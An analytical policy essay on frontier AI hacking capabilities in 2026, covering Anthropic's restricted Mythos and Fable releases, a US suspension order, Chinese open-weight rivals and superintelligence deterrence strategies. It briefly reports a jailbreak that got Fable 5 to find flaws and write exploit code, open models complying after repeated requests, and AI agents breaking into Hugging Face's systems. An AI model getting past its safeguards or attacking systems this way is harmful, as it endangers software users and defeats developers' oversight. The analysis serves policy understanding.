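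The evidence for an industry-wide norm is weaker. Google competes with Anthropic, yet it joined Glasswing as a launch partner and offered Mythos Preview through its cloud service. It and other companies later helped Anthropic draft a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. Google accepted Anthropic's terms as a customer and reseller, but that doesn't show what it would do with an equally capable model of its own. Meta and xAI were not among the launch partners, and neither has made a comparable public commitment to vet the users of its most capable cyber models. A single developer that ignored the norm could undo much of its effect, since an attacker needs only one capable model.

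### Washington steps in

The American government worked with Anthropic from about late April. The White House offices for cyber security and science, the Treasury and the Commerce Department took part, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that, among other things, set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws.

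Ten days later the government went much further. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which limit what people and companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

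The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

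If these tests are right, the order denied foreigners nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government may have feared that the same jailbreak would lead to something worse. The government has not made its reasons public, so outsiders can't check. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

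The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests from ordinary users more often.

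Along with the return, Anthropic promised to let government testers examine both model and safeguards before it broadly releases any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI came under pressure too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

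The policy analyst Dean Ball has called the American approach de facto licensing, which fits what happened in June. No law required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing a model, but the Commerce Department cut off all users' access to two models in one evening, and Anthropic needed its consent to restore access, first for one group of customers and then for the rest. A developer that has seen this will want to know the government's view before releasing anything similar. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some in the AI industry still wanted a more formal vetting process after the dispute ended.

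### What the order meant for allies

The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes a general view among governments that they needed independent verification of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Governments outside the United States needed access to the model to do this. Britain was in the best position because its AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and later helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

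The June order made no exception for allies. On its wording, it covered the British officials who had tested the safeguards as well as the foreign companies in Glasswing. It did not affect Anthropic's other models. But when Mythos 5 became available again, it went to American organisations first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its international partners.

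This affects whether foreign governments will rely on restricted release. As in the worked example on technology races, an offer of access is worth nothing to a rival that expects to lose that access whatever it does. An ally that had followed all of Anthropic's conditions could still have lost Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic can promise access only as long as Washington permits it, so a cautious ally has a reason to build its own capability, much as Britain did with the atomic bomb.

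### Why the companies behaved alike

Imitation can explain only part of the similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is the simplest explanation and the one that matters most for whether a first move can set a norm. OpenAI already had identity checks, an invite-only tier and a "high" risk rating in February, before the Mythos announcement, and would probably have restricted its most permissive models anyway. The announcement may have influenced the timing of GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later, and it certainly gave OpenAI a competitor to distinguish itself from.

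Each company's own test results explain more. OpenAI added restrictions when its models reached new levels of capability, first in February and again with Astra in August. It had also said it would plan for future models as though each might reach the "high" level. Two companies that find the same danger in their models, and can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's by its wording, could easily arrive at the same solution separately. But the companies choose the thresholds and run many of the tests themselves, which weakens this explanation. The British results at least confirm that the capabilities were real.

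Government pressure came too late to have caused the restrictions of February and April. It became important in June, when Washington suspended Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Since then it has been hard to tell how much of either company's caution is voluntary. If the government relaxed its position, the companies' next releases would offer some evidence.

Restricted release can also be good business. It gives large customers access to the model while advertising how powerful it is, and both companies now sell security products built around their restricted models. Commercial interest helps explain why neither company kept a whole model from the public for long. Anthropic's strictest period lasted nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. Commercial interest doesn't explain the whole pattern, however, because delaying a flagship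 such as Astra means forgoing sales.

### Did the restriction buy useful time?

Critics object that restricted release lets a private company decide who can defend themselves. OpenAI made this argument while promoting its own, broader scheme, writing that it did not want defensive capabilities "concentrated in the hands of a few". Anthropic's own figures support the objection, since it had about 200 partners after the June expansion but expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The rest had to wait, while their competitors or suppliers might already be using Mythos.

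The usual reply is that somebody has to go first, and that defenders of widely used software protect everyone who depends on it. The strength of this reply depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed during their head start, because finding a flaw without fixing it doesn't make users safer, and may put them at greater risk if the news leaks.

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and anyone can reuse the count. The May figures below are from a copy that Openwall (2026) preserved, and the November figures are from the current version, Anthropic (2026).

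| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of fixed flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. In May Anthropic said the share was low because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, some fixes appeared without an announcement, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for the flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 known fixes had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open.

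The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published more. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed its list of findings and found that the dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while the detailed list showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the subject, but he worked from Anthropic's published data and still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

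Some of the unfixed reports may be false alarms, because more than 3,000 of the flaws reported by November went to maintainers without an independent check. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they did review.

Companies that own their code fared much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software. That is more than three times the number of fixes Anthropic knew of in all the open-source projects by November. A shortage of people to check reports and write repairs held back the volunteers who maintain open-source software, so early access to a better flaw-finding model mostly lengthened their backlog.

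## Claude Mythos Preview: how China responded

American companies could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing or copy it, but Chinese companies could only copy it. Anthropic doesn't officially offer its Claude models in China, and it gave no Chinese company access to Mythos Preview. The worked example on technology races predicts that a rival will race, even if its chances are poor, when it has been offered nothing that it would lose by racing.

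### Reactions in April

Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic said about the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood in the technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, published a defence of Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an also thought it made sense to let large companies search their own systems for flaws first, because people with little skill could use the model to carry out serious attacks.

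Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary, was more cynical and compared the scheme to collecting protection money. It also pointed out that if American companies stopped selling their best models openly, trailing companies, including Chinese developers, could no longer distill those models and would find it hard even to learn how the models solved problems.

The most specific complaint came from China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices use many of the operating systems and open-source programs in which Mythos was finding flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws and repair their systems early, while Chinese companies would have to find and fix the flaws themselves, which would cost more and leave them exposed for longer.

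This was partly right. Once an open-source project publishes a fix, Chinese users can install it like anyone else, and most American companies were outside Glasswing too. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so anyone who hears about the fix late is at a disadvantage. Software that only Chinese organisations use would gain nothing from Glasswing.

### 360 and its "cyber-nuclear weapon"

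Some Chinese companies already had AI tools for finding software flaws when Anthropic announced Mythos. On 9 April, two days after the announcement, Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) described the results of an automated system built by one of the company's security laboratories. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Tencent presented its work alongside Mythos, but two days is too short a time to build such a system.

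The security company 360 made larger claims. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, reviewed its announcements in April. According to Insurance Journal, 360 had said earlier in 2026 that it had AI tools for finding flaws and linking them into attacks, and claimed to have found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that 360 credited its system with about half of the flaws it found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest it won. 360 also said the system took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone undetected for about eight years.

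At least one of 360's claims is doubtful, because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 said it had found. Benincasa considered 360's abilities significant but didn't think they matched the reasoning that Anthropic described in Mythos. He compared 360's system to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work but doesn't do all of it on its own.

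On 24 June, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a tool called Tulongfeng as China's answer to Mythos. Quartz reports that the tool had found 3,432 flaws by the company's count, and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. The authorities may not have examined the rest. Reuters couldn't verify any of the figures. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind American ones in basic ability. He said 360 made up for this by combining several models with its own security data and automated tools, to work like a professional team instead of a single "genius hacker".

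Zhou argued that China needed such a tool as a deterrent. He calls Mythos one of the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era" in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, and says that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war by deterring each other. He also complained about Glasswing because American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while China couldn't even look at the model (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption*).

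The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear power can display its missiles without making them useless, but a government that reveals which software flaws it knows about helps the other side fix them. Even secret flaws lose their value when someone else finds and fixes them. Zhou's complaint about unequal access is stronger, but it supports defence rather than deterrence. If American agencies can find flaws in Chinese software, China's most direct protection is to find and fix those flaws first.

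Zhou also said the US order in June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 proved that Washington wanted a monopoly. To him, both the order and Anthropic's own restrictions, which the company had presented as protective, looked like attempts to keep a weapon from China. This is how the security dilemma works, although Zhou was selling a product and would have gained from describing the threat this way whatever he believed.

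His speech wasn't government policy, though he sits on China's main political advisory body. It may also have been aimed at Washington. Kıbrıs Manşet's *Çin, yapay zeka tabanlı "siber nükleer silahı" olduğunu iddia etti* reports that James Griffiths, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described the nuclear language as a power play. If so, the claims are better evidence of what 360 wanted Americans to believe than of what Tulongfeng can do.

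### Had Chinese models caught up?

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Within days, news reports were comparing it to Mythos. NDTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the model "can match" Mythos. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that researchers had found that, with additional prompting, both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find bugs as well as Mythos did. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos, so the result suggests that finding such bugs no longer required a model of Mythos's class, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was in that class.

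Government tests found that the open model GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. It matched each open model with a closed one that had performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026, which put it four months behind. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2 separately and also placed its hacking ability at the level of February's Claude Opus 4.6.

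These results put GLM-5.2 level with the models that came just before Mythos. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of joint testing by AISI and CAISI. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The other is the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The table also includes Z.ai's own result for GLM-5.3, which it announced in August.

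| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in the network attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 of 32 | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 of 32 | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | No published result | Z.ai |
| Leading American models | 76.2% | 28.5 of 32 | AISI and CAISI |

The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 browser tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't have used all of the ability shown in the bottom row, whereas anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 could use all of its ability.

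Z.ai claimed on 14 August that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. Given six hours, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Z.ai reported these figures itself. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026), which describes the security company Semgrep's own test of finding flaws in real open-source code, rates the model less highly than Z.ai did.

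The best evidence of a Chinese equivalent to the original Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) on 29 September, the company's testers report giving several models 100 randomly chosen tasks that involved attacking compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of what the program did next in 4% of trials, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on China and might want to stress how dangerous Chinese models have become, but it had no obvious reason to make a competitor look good.

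Most forecasters expected this to take longer. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Chinese developers or open models could reach Mythos's level in six to twelve months. In June, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, predicted that a Chinese model would do so before the end of the year. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) cites an AISI official's June estimate that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Mythos Preview.

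By the end of September, a Chinese model had come close to Anthropic's April model on at least one demanding test. But it had not caught up with the leading American models, which by then were Mythos 5, from June, and GPT-6 Astra, from September.

### A two-week restriction

Z.ai borrowed some of Anthropic's methods when it launched GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. It said the most sensitive hacking functions would be open only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, called the plan a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". He told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay in publishing weights on safety grounds before.

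Z.ai then published the weights, and by early September anyone could download the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely hindered its tests even without such training. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits.

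Z.ai therefore accepted that defenders should have a head start, but not that access should stay restricted afterwards. Two weeks is a very short head start, given that by November open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

A serious argument for openness is that a vetted list always leaves out people who need protection. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have good tools too, and promised to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Open models also suit companies that worry about losing access. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes how the American suspension of Fable 5 raised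 doubts about relying on American AI. Customers who can't count on one supplier will look for another, as buyers of armed drones did.

But open release also gives attackers cheap help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were already worried about this in June. One full attempt at the simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If Chinese companies keep publishing models four to seven months behind the frontier, restricted release can delay the spread of hacking ability by only about that long.

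### Chips and distillation

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need these chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage should slow all three. The founder of an American security company said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked both the best chips and enough data to build a leading model.

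That is one executive's opinion, and the size of the gap doesn't prove or disprove it. Effective controls could explain a lasting American lead, but so could American companies' greater funding and earlier start. The gap in hacking ability narrowed while the controls were in force, which might mean that they don't work well or that the gap would have closed completely without them. Smuggling makes their effect even harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in spite of the controls. If he is right, Kimi K3 doesn't show what a Chinese company can do without restricted chips.

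Chip controls probably do more to delay the next large base model than to delay a specific skill such as hacking. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of data and then improve it through post-training, in which the model practises particular kinds of task. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. Its ExploitBench score still more than doubled within two months. Post-training can also use a lot of computing power, but a company that already has a good base model can make it much better at hacking without repeating the most expensive step.

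The other dispute is over how much Chinese developers copy American models. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign companies of secretly distilling American models and claimed that the copies look comparable on some tests but don't match the originals' full performance. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that the claim about performance was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5.

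The Decoder thinks the test results support the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but very few exploits. A model trained on those answers would do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did.

But a company that had copied nothing and hadn't trained its model to write exploits would get the same results. Fable 5 is also unlikely to have contributed much, because it was on sale for three days in June and then not again until 1 July, and Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot could have used it for some final training, or used older Claude models for longer, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

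Distillation also can't easily explain GLM-5.3's progress in hacking, because Anthropic was blocking the answers Z.ai would have needed. Founder Park had predicted in April that restricted models would leave Chinese developers with nothing to copy. The restrictions may have slowed them, but Z.ai seems to have found another way to improve its model, by letting it practise.

### What the Chinese government did

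The Chinese government reacted more slowly than the companies did, and its reaction was harder to read. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report from before President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. According to unnamed sources, officials feared that the United States would use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and resented that Anthropic denied it to China even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that stole American technology. Penalties on Anthropic would have been mostly symbolic, since it does no business in China.

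The clearest official statement came in September from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. He was more concerned about political security than about Mythos. The first of the six risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and threaten the country's political security.

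Chen also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an international public good. These positions fit China's promotion of open models abroad, but his warning gives the government a reason to restrict them. If an American model that can find and exploit flaws endangers Chinese infrastructure, so does a similar Chinese model that criminals can download.

Some officials seem to have seen the problem. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Later that month, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", while praising openness. In September the internet regulator published a new framework that treats loss of control as a core risk, but it is only guidance.

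A limit on overseas access would mean China had accepted a rule like the American one while still racing. It would resemble Washington's June order more than Anthropic's original policy, because it would select users by country rather than by whether they defend important software. The government's motive would also matter, since regulators might want to keep hacking tools from criminals, stop foreign competitors from studying Chinese technology, or keep an advantage for their own intelligence services.

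Chinese regulators had the means to act, since China already reviews public AI services before launch. Yet Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than two months after the Reuters report. Either the regulators hadn't decided whether to act, or they didn't consider this model dangerous enough. In July, ChinaTalk had described three possibilities: China would release a model of this kind freely, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it secret. Z.ai briefly tried a version of the second option with GLM-5.3 before releasing the model freely.

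### How much did Mythos change?

Much of the Chinese activity would have happened anyway. 360 and Tencent had their flaw-finding systems before April. Z.ai already had a model with notable hacking ability in April, and it and Moonshot were competing to build better general models for reasons unrelated to Mythos. GPT-5.5 arrived soon after Mythos and would have caused similar alarm.

Mythos most clearly affected what people said and how they presented their products. Zhou built his June launch around it, Z.ai echoed the language of Glasswing, and a minister named Mythos in print. None of these is a new budget or programme, which would be better evidence of counter-racing.

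GLM-5.3 is the best candidate for a case where a Chinese lab changed its work because of Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. If Z.ai started this training because of Mythos, that would be counter-racing. But in the model card, Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, which sounds more like a side effect of training the model to program. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither gives Mythos as the reason. Mythos probably made Chinese companies put more effort into finding vulnerabilities, but the evidence is weaker than for Google's response to ChatGPT.

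### Could access have changed the response?

Anthropic could have offered Chinese organisations some help with defence. IDC's analysts objected that China was shut out of the repairs, and officials reportedly resented the lack of access for ordinary use. An offer would have answered both complaints and made it harder for Zhou to claim that Glasswing existed to expose Chinese systems. It would also have protected people outside China, since much of the vulnerable software is the same everywhere.

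The main argument against giving Chinese organisations access to Mythos is that Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report the flaws they find to government agencies before disclosing them publicly. Benincasa warns that security agencies can use these reports to break into systems. A Chinese bank that used Mythos to find a flaw in a common operating system would have had to tell the state, possibly months before anyone else had a fix. The agency receiving the report could then attack any foreign organisation running the same system. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but this would be unlikely to persuade Washington to give China access to more of them.

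Anthropic would also have struggled to check what its Chinese users were doing. In September it described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that had used Claude to automate a search for flaws and found several in a major security product. This work could have been part of a defensive review or preparation for an attack.

A narrower offer would have avoided some of these dangers. Anthropic could have scanned software used mainly in China without handing over the model, then sent the results to the companies that made the software. For software used worldwide, it could have told Chinese operators about a fix shortly before publication, once the fix was ready to install. China's security agencies would have learned about some flaws slightly early, but would have had little time to exploit them.

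Even this would probably not have stopped the race. It might have satisfied IDC's analysts, who had complained about slow repairs, but Zhou wanted a capability that no foreign government could take away. Washington's June order, issued two weeks before he spoke, supported his view. It cut off US allies overnight, so a Chinese company could hardly have relied on Anthropic's promise of continued help.

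## A bid for superintelligence: racing, sabotage or agreement

Chinese developers needed only months to build something close to Mythos Preview. But a country whose rival builds superintelligence first might never get the chance to catch up, because the lead could let the rival impose its will on everyone else. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasts of how rivals would respond draw on theory, nuclear history, and what companies and governments did in 2026.

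The usual reason for expecting such a large lead is that AI may take over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that rate, a country that started six months before its rival would gain five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival's own speed-up began.

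### Lead first, then offer terms

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and use its lead to gain "robust military superiority". It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that countries with superintelligence would have complete dominance over those without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites both men as advocates of an American-led effort to reach superintelligence first.

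The worked example on technology races gives this strategy some support. In it, even a rival with a good chance of success accepted an offer that it would forfeit by racing. A coalition that controlled the best chips and models would have something valuable to offer, and could probably detect a large competing project. A comfortable lead would also give it time to test its systems.

But the rival has to believe that the offer will last. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work on it. He considers building the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He expects the United States to be reluctant to constrain itself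 this much. He adds that crushing China might not be worthwhile even for a dominant United States, since a war would divert resources from rapid economic growth and might destroy American cities. But China would have to trust every later American government to reach the same conclusion.

The offer looks best to a rival once the rival is convinced it will lose, but that is also when it has the strongest motive to attack.

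In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States that can't tell how far their rivals have got assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises of 1945 to 1962. Faster development would shorten this period if others could see it happening. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for instance by simulating how an adversary would interpret a blockade.

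This is an argument for openness. Kreps assumes governments can observe one another's test results and the scale of training, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A state seeking a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to hide its progress. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do, and that companies now test some models for days or weeks before release, whereas they used to hold models back for months.

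### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a rival would wait to be offered an agreement. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that an American bid for superintelligence would threaten China whether or not it succeeded. If the United States lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, China would be at its mercy. They expect that China would disable the project before it was finished, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Since both sides can foresee this, both should be deterred from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

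They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model's weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints its developers.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
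5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against all this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to know in advance how the other would escalate, large data centres to be built far from cities, and inspections so that neither side attacks a site that only runs chatbots. They expect the standoff to be temporary and to give both sides a reason to accept verification.

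Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give the forecast about a 25% chance of being right. The numbers are guesses, but because all three claims must hold, each would need a probability of about 80% for the forecast to be more likely than not.

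One reason to doubt that China would attack is that it might misjudge the consequences of American technical progress, which it could probably follow through espionage. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models can lead to superintelligence. China may also notice too late if progress is very fast, or keep up and have no need to attack if it is slow.

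The lack of a clear threshold is another problem. A nuclear attack is a single event, but a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, just as states have seized pieces of land small enough for the victim to let go. Delaney, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also make its limits clear by starting with small attacks, leaving time to negotiate.

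But small attacks may not send that message. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A developer that blames a failed run on its own mistakes won't take it as a warning and will try again. A government that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

The most serious objection to sabotage is the risk of escalation. China might fear American retaliation, especially if the United States had publicly promised it. The United States might not believe Chinese threats, because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, as it had with the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The states that have suffered sabotage or air strikes on their nuclear programmes,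 such as Iran and Syria, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A rival may also prefer theft to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. The weak security that makes sabotage possible also lets a rival copy the model. Copying carries less risk of war, although a country short of chips might be unable to compete even with the same model. If copying fails, covert interference seems fairly likely and missile strikes much less likely.

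Whether MAIM would happen is separate from whether it is desirable. Delaney points out that someone who wants the standoff would deliberately keep security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was being done and had less violent options than missiles. Someone who would rather the United States win would harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. A government can't do both, but research on verification would help in either case.

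### A bid that defeats itself

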